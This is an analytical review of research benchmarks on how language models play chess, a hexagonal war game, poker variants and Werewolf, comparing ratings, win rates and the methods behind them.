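The rating scale's zero point is arbitrary, so Gemini 3 Pro's 1325 is not comparable to a human rating of 1325. Its 316-point lead over o3 is meaningful, and implies an expected score of about 86% against o3. The margin of error is roughly 100 points either way, which is too large to rank the two Gemini models against each other, or o3 against GPT-5.2.

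The researchers' calibration against Stockfish doesn't settle how the models compare with human players, because the technical report doesn't print the converted ratings.

Using Stockfish to evaluate the games was more informative. The researchers had it estimate each side's chance of winning after every move, then averaged the results over many games. The models are roughly level in the opening, but in the middlegame the two Gemini models steadily build an advantage and the weakest models steadily fall behind.

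Illegal moves follow the same pattern, with only about 10% to 20% of retries coming early in games that had many. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorised openings partly explain why the early moves are mostly legal. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. Models often made the mistake of leaving their own king in check.

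A harness that lists the legal moves can help show whether weak models lose mainly because they fail to track the pieces or because they plan badly.

### A ladder of fixed programs

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used such a harness and replaced the tournament between models with a ladder of conventional programs from Botzone, an online platform where people submit game-playing programs. The level 0 program picks legal moves at random. Programs at each higher level typically win 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. A model climbs as long as it wins at least half of its decisive games. Because the programs don't change, a model can be compared with one tested a year later.

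Every large model beat random play at chess, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B then lost all 32 games to the level 1 program. Listing the legal moves was not enough to make them good players. GPT-5.2 did much better at level 1, with 3 wins, 28 draws and 1 loss, but lost all 32 games at level 2. The scoring leaves out draws, so GPT-5.2 advanced to level 2 on the basis of four decisive games. It would still have scored 53% if each draw had counted as half a win, and 28 draws is a strong result against a program that beat the other models every time.

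This is nearly the reverse of the Game Arena result, where Gemini 3 Pro is almost 400 points ahead of GPT-5.2. The prompts may be part of the reason. The BotzoneBench prompt shows the board in its own code, in which "PWF1" is a white pawn that has already moved. It also leaves out the record of moves in standard notation that Game Arena provides. A model that relies on familiar chess text would play worse with these changes. But the two studies also differ in other ways, including BotzoneBench's limit of 300 seconds per move, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference.

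In the other board games, Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of the other four large models. It reached level 5 in both Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row on a 15×15 board, and Ataxx, a game of copying and capturing pieces on a 7×7 board. The others reached level 3 in both games. In Reversi, Gemini reached level 4 and the others reached level 1 or 2.

Li, Lu and colleagues describe the top models as comparable to mid-to-high-tier game programs. For board games, "mid-tier" seems more accurate. In Gomoku, Gemini won 19 of 32 games against level 4 programs, which rank above about 37% of the programs on the platform. It lost 28 of 32 against level 5 programs, which rank above about 72%.

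A careful player can always draw at tic-tac-toe, and Gemini drew all 32 games against a perfect program. Yet GPT-5.2 lost 17, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 13, while Qwen3-235B lost only one. The researchers ran every model at its default settings, which may involve little reasoning for some models, so these results probably understate what the models could do with more reasoning.

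### Newer models

The strongest models are now much better at chess. In the November 2026 list by Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating, 1648, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1459 and GPT-6 Astra at 1437. Anthropic's models have moved from near the bottom to fairly close to the leaders, with Claude Fable 5.2 rated 1315. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 817 points above GPT-5.2, which was fourth in the earlier list, so its expected score against GPT-5.2 is about 99%.

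Two other sources place recent models on the scale of Lichess, a free chess site where new players start at 1500. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested models in 32 games each against eight engines of different strengths. Its own specially trained model, QUEEN, reached 2697. A Gemini model was more than 450 points lower, which puts it below about 2250, and OpenAI's Sol was more than 600 points lower, below about 2100. Both were set to high reasoning effort. An independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, estimates GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games, with a 95% interval from 1895 to 2096. It rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, but from only 11 games.

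These figures are typical of strong amateurs. Gemini 4 Carbon may be better, since it is 211 points above Astra on Game Arena. Chess engines remain far stronger than any of these models.

*ChessArena* (Liu et al., 2026) found much weaker play. None of its 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. This is most likely because the study tested weaker or older models, though differences between harnesses could also have contributed.

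### Search, pattern knowledge or both?

In Google's own account, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that language models, like people, narrow down the possible moves using pattern recognition and "intuition" rather than brute-force calculation. She points to reasoning in which the Gemini models discuss piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. This is weak evidence for her claim, because a model could write about pawn structure but choose its move for some other reason. Even a player who searches could use these ideas to decide which lines to search.

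A high rating is not enough to show that a model looks ahead. Better evidence for this comes from models that do no written search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an estimated rating of about 1700 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI model that outputs its next move without any reasoning. It also cites a small DeepMind network that reached 2895 in fast games on Lichess without search. DeepMind trained this network to judge chess positions, so it isn't a general language model, but it shows how well a model can play using pattern knowledge.

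QUEEN further complicates the distinction between search and pattern knowledge, because a model can learn patterns from search done during training and then use them when it plays. Its developers trained it on the results of search, a method they call iterative search distillation. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one drop.

The amount of text a model writes is also a poor guide to its strength. In the November list, GPT-5.5 uses about 13,800 tokens (word fragments) per move and is rated 1245, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses about 2,200 and is rated 1315. Within one family, writing more does seem to go with playing better. Gemini 4 Carbon uses more than five times as many tokens as Gemini 4 Argon and is rated 276 points higher, though the two may differ in other ways.

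A model with pattern knowledge might have memorised particular sequences of moves, or it might have learned general features of good positions that carry over to new ones. Game Arena used set openings to test for memorisation. In the normal games, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the most heavily analysed openings, so a model might have ranked highly because it knew that opening well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore started the second set of games after one move by each side, using 20 popular pairs of moves from Lichess. As the table shows, the ratings barely changed, and differences between the models again emerged in the middlegame.

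This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one favourite opening. It rules out little else, because all 20 openings are popular and the models have presumably read about every one. Most middlegame positions are new, so the leading models can't be replaying whole games from memory, but they could still be applying general patterns learned from chess text. Starting games from a shuffled back rank would be a harder test.

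Comparing chess with other board games also suggests that knowledge of the particular game matters. Gemini 4 Carbon leads at chess but comes last in Dots and Boxes. If its success at chess came from a general ability to look ahead, it should do better at Dots and Boxes. Games that no one has written about would be a cleaner test, and researchers have begun to generate them, though most of these games also include hidden information.

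### Can a model think for too long?

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that written reasoning helps. Its benchmark, STAR, is a two-player, zero-sum war game on a 15×15 grid of hexagons. Each side starts with the same units and tries to defeat the other's, using forests, hills and cities for protection. Unlike in chess, enemy units stay hidden until they come into view, but the game demands the same kind of planning several moves ahead. The researchers built this version themselves, so there should be little or no recorded expert play to memorise.

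Models can think for as long as they like in the turn-based setting, but in the real-time setting the battle continues while they think. The table compares two pairs of models, each with a "Thinking" version trained to reason at length and an "Instruct" version that answers more directly.

| Win rate | Turn-based | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
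| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |

Models that reason do better in turn-based play but worse in real time. Differences in training don't fully explain the turn-based advantage, since the same model, Qwen3-8B, won 30% of the time with reasoning on and 8% with it off. In real time, the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B took 95 actions per game, compared with 492 for the Instruct version, and its better moves didn't make up for the difference.

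The sizes of these effects are less certain. Different sets of models played in the two settings, so comparing the two versions within a column is safer than comparing one model across columns. Each model had 13 opponents, and several of the turn-based win rates are exact multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that these rates are based on few results per pairing. Most of the models were also small or older.

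Besides win rates and ordinary Elo, Li, Chen and colleagues use a rating that rewards quick wins with few losses. After each game, it multiplies the usual Elo change by

$$M = 1 + \alpha\, U + \beta\, T,$$

where $U$ is the share of units that survive and $T$ is higher for shorter games. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. Kimi-K2-Thinking rises from 1149 to 1206 under this rating in turn-based play, while Kimi-K2-Instruct falls from 880 to 835. The researchers take falls like this as a sign that weak models win only at great cost. That doesn't follow, because $M$ is never below 1, and multiplying every change by a number above 1 pushes strong models up and weak ones down however they win.

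Slow reasoning seems to make models lose games they would otherwise win, but it can't explain every loss, since Kimi-K2-Instruct also did badly in real time despite answering more directly. The delay also depends partly on the computers running the model. GLM-4.6 had the best real-time win rate, 75%, which Li, Chen and colleagues attribute partly to fast servers that let it reason without falling behind.

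## How well do they play poker and other games with hidden cards?

In chess, the best move in a given position is best every time, but good poker also depends on how often a player takes each action, because predictable play lets opponents infer the player's cards. Specialised programs mastered two-player poker in the late 2010s using large amounts of computing. Libratus, for example, used over 15 million core-hours (Li, Wang and Huang, *PokerSkill*, 2026). A language model has to rely on what it learned in training and what it writes before each action.

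### Why a perfect player bluffs

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put an ante of 1 chip into the pot and take one card. The first player can check or bet 1 more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the ante. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and if they bet, the first player has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

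If the first player bets only with kings, a second player who holds the queen can fold to every bet, so the first player never wins more than the ante with a king. To win more, the first player also has to bet with some jacks. Folding a queen costs the second player 1. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If $b$ is the probability that a bet comes from a jack, calling earns $2b - 2(1-b) = 4b - 2$ on average, which equals $-1$, the same as folding, when $b = 1/4$. The right mixture is therefore one bluff for every three real bets, so a player who bets every king should bet a third of the jacks.

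At equilibrium, the second player must also randomize, calling a bet a third of the time with a queen and, after a check, bluffing a third of the time with a jack. The table gives the first player's average result against that opponent.

| First player's card | Bet | Check |
|---|---|---|
| King | +7/6 | +7/6 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Jack | −1 | −1 |

Averaging the best result for each card gives −1/18, so even with perfect play the first player loses one chip every 18 hands on average, because they have to act first.

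With a king or a jack, betting and checking earn the same. A first player who bets every king and never bluffs a jack therefore still averages −1/18 and loses nothing by being so honest. But an opponent who notices will fold every queen to a bet. The first player has the king and the second the queen in one deal out of six, and the king now wins 1 chip in those deals instead of an average of 4/3. This costs the first player 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 per hand and doubles the loss to 1/9. (The calculation assumes that the first player handles queens correctly, by checking them and calling two thirds of the bets that follow.)

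Betting a queen loses a sixth of a chip on average, even against an opponent who doesn't adjust, because jacks fold and kings call. This is a mistake of value, meaning an action that loses money against an equilibrium opponent. Never bluffing a jack is a mistake of frequency, meaning the player uses only equilibrium actions but in the wrong proportions. It loses nothing until an opponent adjusts.

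### Full-scale poker against a near-perfect opponent

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested language models at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, two players each get two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages with a round of betting at each stage. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The models played against GTO Wizard AI, a program made by the researchers' employer, GTO Wizard, which sells poker training. ("GTO" stands for game-theory optimal, poker players' term for equilibrium play.) The program approximates an equilibrium and does not adjust to its opponent. In 2022, it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

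Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds, and the prompt described only the current hand. Since luck can easily decide a match of this length, the researchers used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much the cards and the opponent's random choices helped each side and subtracts the estimate. It leaves the expected score unchanged and needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. GPT-5.4 finished ahead by 29 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21, but after the adjustment both had clearly lost.

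| Player | Luck-adjusted bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 |
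| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| A program that acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 did 120 big blinds per 100 hands better than GPT-4, an improvement that took OpenAI less than three years. The margins of error are too large to rank the top four entries. GPT-5.4 lost about three times as much when it didn't reason before acting.

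The best models lose to GTO Wizard AI at about the same rate as Slumbot, the champion program of 2018. Comparing them with people is harder. Provost and colleagues give 5 bb/100 as a typical win rate for a strong professional, but no professional played the benchmark, and beating human opponents at that rate is a different task from limiting losses to a program.

In April and May 2026, Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same opponent with a generic prompt. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.3 is within the margin of error. Neither paper covers GPT-6 Astra or the other models of autumn 2026.

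Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards shared a suit in about 2% of hands, and every language model tested made the same error. In one hand, GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades but treated them as suited. The notation may be part of the cause, because "9s" means the nine of spades, while "Q9s" means a queen and a nine of the same suit. In all five examples of this error that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade. Writing out the suits as words in the prompt would test this explanation. Being suited usually adds only a few percentage points to a hand's chance of winning, so these errors probably explain little of the 16 bb/100.

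The models also mix their actions too little. When the opponent raises before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 re-raises with only its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. Its re-raise therefore reveals a strong hand, just as a bet does when a Kuhn poker player never bluffs. Provost and colleagues found that models reason about how to play the hand they have and do not seem to consider all the hands they could hold in the same position. An equilibrium player has to consider all of them, because the opponent is responding to the whole set.

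GTO Wizard AI never exploits this habit, so the 16 bb/100 comes entirely from plays that lose value even against an opponent that doesn't adapt. Provost and colleagues think the models are "likely highly exploitable". Their charts of the models' choices make this believable, but they did not measure it, so we don't know whether an opponent that adapted would win much more than 16 bb/100 or only slightly more.

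### Small games that nobody has played before

Language models have an advantage in Texas hold'em because their training data includes a great deal about it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this advantage by generating new card games. Its program assembles two-player, zero-sum betting games from parts such as betting rounds, auctions, card swaps and chances to peek at an opponent's hand. It discards games that run too long or strongly favour one seat. From 2,000 accepted games, the researchers chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

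One of these games uses an eight-card deck and gives each player three cards and 10 chips, with an ante of 3. A player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. If either player holds a pair, there is an extra round in which both players choose at the same time. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A model has to learn these rules from the rulebook.

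Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, which the researchers repeated with the seats swapped. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who the opponent was. If $y$ is the chips that model $i$ gains minus the chips that model $j$ gains, the strengths $\alpha$ come from fitting

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is luck and the strengths of the twelve models add up to zero. Winning 3 chips counts as a margin of 6, because the opponent loses 3.

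| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
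| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The asterisks mark models that joined in September 2026 and met only three to five opponents each. GPT-6 Astra may or may not be better than the next three models. Its predicted margin against Llama 3.3 is 3.28, which means it would win about 1.6 chips per deal.

The gap between the best and worst models is wider when the right action depends heavily on what happens later in the deal. It is 5.2 chips on the eight games where this is most true, compared with 3.3 over all 50. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes. On a somewhat different list of the eight hardest games, the gap is 1.7 times as wide as usual in chips but only 1.35 times as wide after adjusting for stakes.

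Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the games and had ten models play 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

The researchers then scored 66,306 individual decisions by their regret, meaning how much worse the model's action was than the best one against an equilibrium opponent. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The share of zero-regret decisions fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third for the frontier models as a group, and from 89% to 69% for the weakest models. The results for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because the others were too large to score.

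### Why the same models lose at one and break even at the other

GPT-5.4 loses 18 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI in hold'em, but it is among the strongest players in other games where frontier models compete well against perfect play. Both tests use an opponent that does not adapt, so they detect only mistakes that lower a model's expected winnings against a fixed strategy. The models must be making more of these mistakes in hold'em, or making ones that lose more.

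The size of the game explains part of this. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that the full tree of possible hands in no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{164}$ positions, while one computer can solve each of the 27 small games. A larger game has more unfamiliar situations where a model can make mistakes. The drop in zero-regret decisions from the easiest to the hardest generated games fits this, and the hardest of these remain unsolved.

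Players can lose more chips per mistake when stacks are deeper. In the eight-card game, a player has 7 chips left after the ante and cannot lose much more than the pot is already worth. In the hold'em test, players start each hand with 200 big blinds, so a pot can grow to more than a hundred times its starting size. A player who makes three decisions per hand and gets 99% of them exactly right makes three mistakes every hundred hands. If those mistakes lose a little over 5 big blinds each, the player loses 16 bb/100. A model could therefore play the small games almost perfectly and still lose steadily at hold'em without making mistakes any more often.

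The frontier models' break-even result also has a margin of error. Its interval includes a loss of 0.24 chips per deal, which would be a serious weakness in a game with an ante of 1.

Neither test shows how much an attentive opponent could win. In Kuhn poker, a first player who never bluffs a jack has zero regret in every decision, because checking a jack is as good as betting it against an equilibrium opponent. A model that scores 99.1% could be playing this way. Models rarely randomised as the equilibrium requires, as in matrix games, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain about 0.06 chips per deal from this habit in the top models, which is close to what a player loses by never bluffing in Kuhn poker. But the estimate assumes that a model's other moves are at equilibrium, so it may miss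 errors that add up over a whole deal. Nobody has a comparable figure for hold'em.

Results on the small games may still predict a good deal about a model's strength elsewhere. The order of models on the GENSTRAT leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results on ten newly generated betting games and 0.83 with results on ten games without betting. On six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the pooled correlation was 0.95. It was still 0.90 after the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, a general chatbot leaderboard, although with ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. All these games use the same engine, and the models range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are level on the GENSTRAT leaderboard, but in Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, Gemini lost 13 bb/100 more than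 GPT-5.4, a difference of about three standard errors.

### When the models play each other

A player who exploits weak opponents can win more than one who plays near the equilibrium, so a tournament between models rewards skills other than equilibrium play. Game Arena's poker tournament, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran with ten models from early 2026, is by far the largest such tournament. Each pair played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, for a total of 900,000, and each player started every hand with 100 big blinds. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice and swapped the players' cards and seats the second time.

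The table gives each model's win rate. It also shows how often, before the shared cards appear, the model raises when it acts first, folds to an opponent's raise, and re-raises after an opponent's raise.

| Model | bb/100 | Raises first | Folds to a raise | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
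| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against all nine opponents. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the same platform's chess ratings, came eighth. It folded hands that other models and poker solvers routinely play, and gave up the blinds each time. The winners played many hands and bet aggressively, but that style is not enough by itself, because GPT-5 mini raised even more often than GPT-5.2 and finished 141 big blinds per 100 hands behind it. Most of that difference must come from decisions later in the hand.

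Since the game is zero-sum, the win rates add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the four losing models' combined losses. On average, matches against GPT-5 mini added 10.5 bb/100 to the overall win rate of each of the other nine models.

Grok 4's results show how much a model's performance can depend on its opponents. It lost 60 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, nearly as much as a program that always folds, yet it came third on Game Arena. There it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings but won some of them by large margins, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. It re-raised with 57% of hands, which puts a lot of money at risk with weak cards. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's success mainly to exploiting weaker opponents. A near-equilibrium program won't fold too often in response to re-raises, so the habit presumably just loses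 money against it. The two tests also used different stack sizes and prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

### Do they adapt to an opponent?

Game Arena's designers wanted to test opponent modelling, so they let each model read the record of the current 100-hand sequence with every card revealed. With that much information, a few dozen hands might be enough to spot an opponent's biggest recurring mistakes.

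It is still unknown whether the models used this information. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report win rates over whole matches and do not compare early hands with late ones. Grok 4's results against weak models are consistent with both exploitation and a fixed, very aggressive style. A better test would have the same models play the same deals with and without the record of earlier hands. If a model's advantage grew over the 100 hands only when it had the record, the model would be adapting.

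Exploiting an opponent requires working out how it plays and then finding a good response. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian and colleagues tested only the second step. Three language models wrote complete strategies as programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the opponent's strategy in the prompt. Being told the strategy improved the average margin by 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

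In five solved games, the researchers scored each result from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best). When told its opponent's strategy, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, where values above 1 reflect sampling error. Llama 3.3 stayed at 0.53. The frontier models can therefore find close to the best response in a small game if they are told the opponent's strategy.

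The models' own reasoning about the opponent seems to help less. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score 9,778 pieces of written reasoning for planning, use of private information and opponent modelling. More planning was associated with higher margins in games that demand planning, and the same was true of using private information. Opponent modelling showed no such link. This is only a correlation, and opponent modelling had little chance to help because a model played each opponent for only one deal and saw only a handful of actions. The newer models' success at finding patterns in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors suggests that it could help more in a longer match.

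Longer poker matches with memory have so far produced little clear evidence. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands and let each model update its own notebook after every hand. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most, 15,730 chips, and Kimi K2 lost 12,558. Based on the variation between tournaments, Claude's total is about three standard errors above zero, while Grok 4's second-place gain of 3,705 is only about one.

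Singla and colleagues tested memory by comparing tournaments in which a model kept its notes from the previous one with tournaments in which it started without them. With notes, GPT-5.4 did better by 115 chips per tournament, while Kimi K2 did worse by 109 and Claude by 43. The researchers conclude that memory helps some models and hurts others, but each model played only ten pairs of tournaments and none of the differences is significant at the 5% level, so the notes may have made no difference. The paper describes the opponents' aliases as stable within a session. If these changed between sessions, notes about a particular player would have been useless in the next tournament.

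The same paper scores each model on nine skills, including bluffing, bet sizing and opponent reading. Grok 4 had the best score for opponent reading, at 0.46 out of 1. Part of that score reflects how specific a model's written remarks about its opponents are, and specific remarks don't necessarily win money. Claude won the tournaments but came only fifth on the average of the nine scores. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign that a single ranking hides important differences. It could just as well mean that an equally weighted average of the nine scores is a poor measure of what wins at poker.

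### What outside help adds

If models misread their cards and choose badly in unfamiliar situations, a better harness might fix much of the problem without training. Li and colleagues built one, PokerSkill, using rules written by experienced players. Before each decision, ordinary code works out what hand the model has, how the shared cards affect it and what the betting so far suggests. The code then adds only the relevant advice to the prompt, from a set that covers about 60 betting situations and 23 types of hand.

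The code also limits the model's options by giving each hand a budget for attack and another for defence. The amount remaining is

$$B_{\text{rem}} = B(h, c) - \sum_t w(a_t) ,$$

where $B(h,c)$ is the starting budget for a hand of type $h$ in context $c$, and $w(a_t)$ is the weight of each earlier bet, which is higher for larger bets. A medium-strength hand might have enough to call one bet but not three. This stops a model from making a series of calls that each look reasonable but together risk far too much on a weak hand. The model chooses among the options that are left.

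| Player | Generic prompt, bb/100 | With PokerSkill, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules with no language model | n/a | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

With this help, all three models lost about half as much or less to GTO Wizard AI. The last row shows the result for code that always took the first option the rules permitted, with no language model involved. It did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 with the rules clearly did better than this code, by 7.5 bb/100 with a standard error of about 2.8. The two Claude models with the rules also did better than the code, but by amounts that could be luck. Always taking the first option is a crude way to use the rules, so a slightly more sophisticated program might close some of the gap.

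Li and colleagues think the models already know the relevant poker concepts but fail to pick the one that should decide a given hand. But their harness also gives the model a reading of its cards, which could account for much of the benefit. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the board and wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair. Running the models with the card-reading code but without the strategic advice would separate the two explanations.

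The title of the PokerSkill paper claims "expert-level" play. No human experts took part, so the claim rests on the models losing less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. That score doesn't show whether the models became harder to exploit. PokerSkill includes tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand, but the model still has to choose in those proportions, and language models are bad at that without a source of random numbers.

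In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) let a model query a solver for actions. The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for poker. It plays the game against itself many times and, at each decision, shifts towards actions with high regret, meaning those that would have done better than its past play. As in matrix games, when both sides have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium.

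The researchers first tested eight older models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, without help and found three recurring faults. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. For example, GPT-4o dismissed a king and a ten as weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. The tiny Qwen2.5-3B argued for folding a ten and a three, then raised.

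They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, to imitate the solver's decisions, and separately trained it to call the solver during play. The table gives the model's total result in chips over 100 games against equilibrium-seeking programs. Leduc hold'em is similar to Kuhn poker but slightly larger, and limit hold'em is Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
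|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | −36 | −68.5 | −101 |
| Trained to imitate the solver | −2 | −34 | −70 |
| Trained to call the solver | not reported | −3 | −5 |

Imitation was nearly enough in the three-card game but much less effective in the larger ones, which again suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the size of the game. When the model could call the solver, it almost broke even. Lin and colleagues attribute the small remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the solver, but losses this small over 100 games can't be distinguished from bad luck.

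A model that calls a solver mostly passes on the solver's moves, so its results are weak evidence of its own judgement. For building a poker player, though, a solver has an advantage over PokerSkill's written advice because it can supply the correct probability for each action. If the harness also makes the random draw, the model doesn't have to randomise.

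## How do they behave when winning requires lying or catching a liar?

Players in hidden-role games mislead each other by talking, whereas poker players do it mainly by betting. A few players secretly form one team and know who their teammates are, while the rest form a larger team and don't know whom to trust. In Werewolf, the werewolves kill a player each night, and by day everyone talks and votes on whom to exile. The villagers win if they exile every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number.

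The game is zero-sum between the teams because one team's win is the other's loss, and players on the same team win or lose together. Payoffs need not sum to zero across individual players, because six players win when the villagers do and only two when the werewolves do. The guarantees for two-player games don't apply, because the villagers can't act as one player without knowing who is on their side.

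In Werewolf, the villagers outnumber the werewolves but usually lose if they learn nothing from the conversation. Suppose a game starts at night with two werewolves and six villagers who have no special powers. The werewolves kill one villager each night, and the players choose each day's exile at random. The first exile has a 2/7 chance of removing a werewolf, and the villagers win the game 8 times in 35, or about 23% of the time.

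### Werewolf on Game Arena

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games of Werewolf with eight models from early 2026. Each game had two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor who protects one player each night. The players spoke in turn for up to two rounds a day, then voted one after another.

Under the usual rules, the villagers had a strategy that required little judgement. The seer announced their role immediately and the doctor protected them every night, so the werewolves couldn't stop the seer from checking one player after another. To break this strategy, the researchers barred the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, among other rule changes.

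The researchers rate models by comparing them in the same role. If $v(a, r)$ is the share of games that model $a$ wins in role $r$, its advantage over model $b$ in that role is

$$u = v(a, r) - v(b, r) .$$

A model's rating is its average advantage over a weighted mixture of rivals and roles. The weights favour the roles where models differ most clearly, but the method spreads them as widely as it can so that the ranking doesn't depend on one noisy role. A rating of −5 means the model wins about five percentage points less often than the models in the comparison.

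| Model | Werewolf rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.4 | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.3 | −2.0 to −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.7 | −4.3 to −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.2 | −6.1 to −4.4 |
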